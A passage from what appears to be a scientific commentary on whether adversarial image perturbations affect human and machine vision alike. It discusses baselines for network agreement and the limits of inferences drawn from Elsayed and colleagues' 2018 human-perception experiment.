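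The reviewers also asked how well two networks trained on separate sets of pictures would agree on these images. If the networks agreed only at chance level, then the same result between people and a network would not show a special difference between human and machine vision. The same kind of baseline would help with averaged perturbations. If people can name the object from the averaged pattern, the pattern contains information about the object, but this doesn't show that the network used that information.

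Perturbations can also change what people see in ordinary photographs. Menn and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which targeted perturbations lowered people's accuracy by about 10% when the pictures appeared for 60 to 70 milliseconds. Elsayed's group designed the perturbations to fool several networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the retina. Like averaging, this favours patterns that work on many networks, so we can infer little from the result about whether people would respond to a perturbation made for just one.
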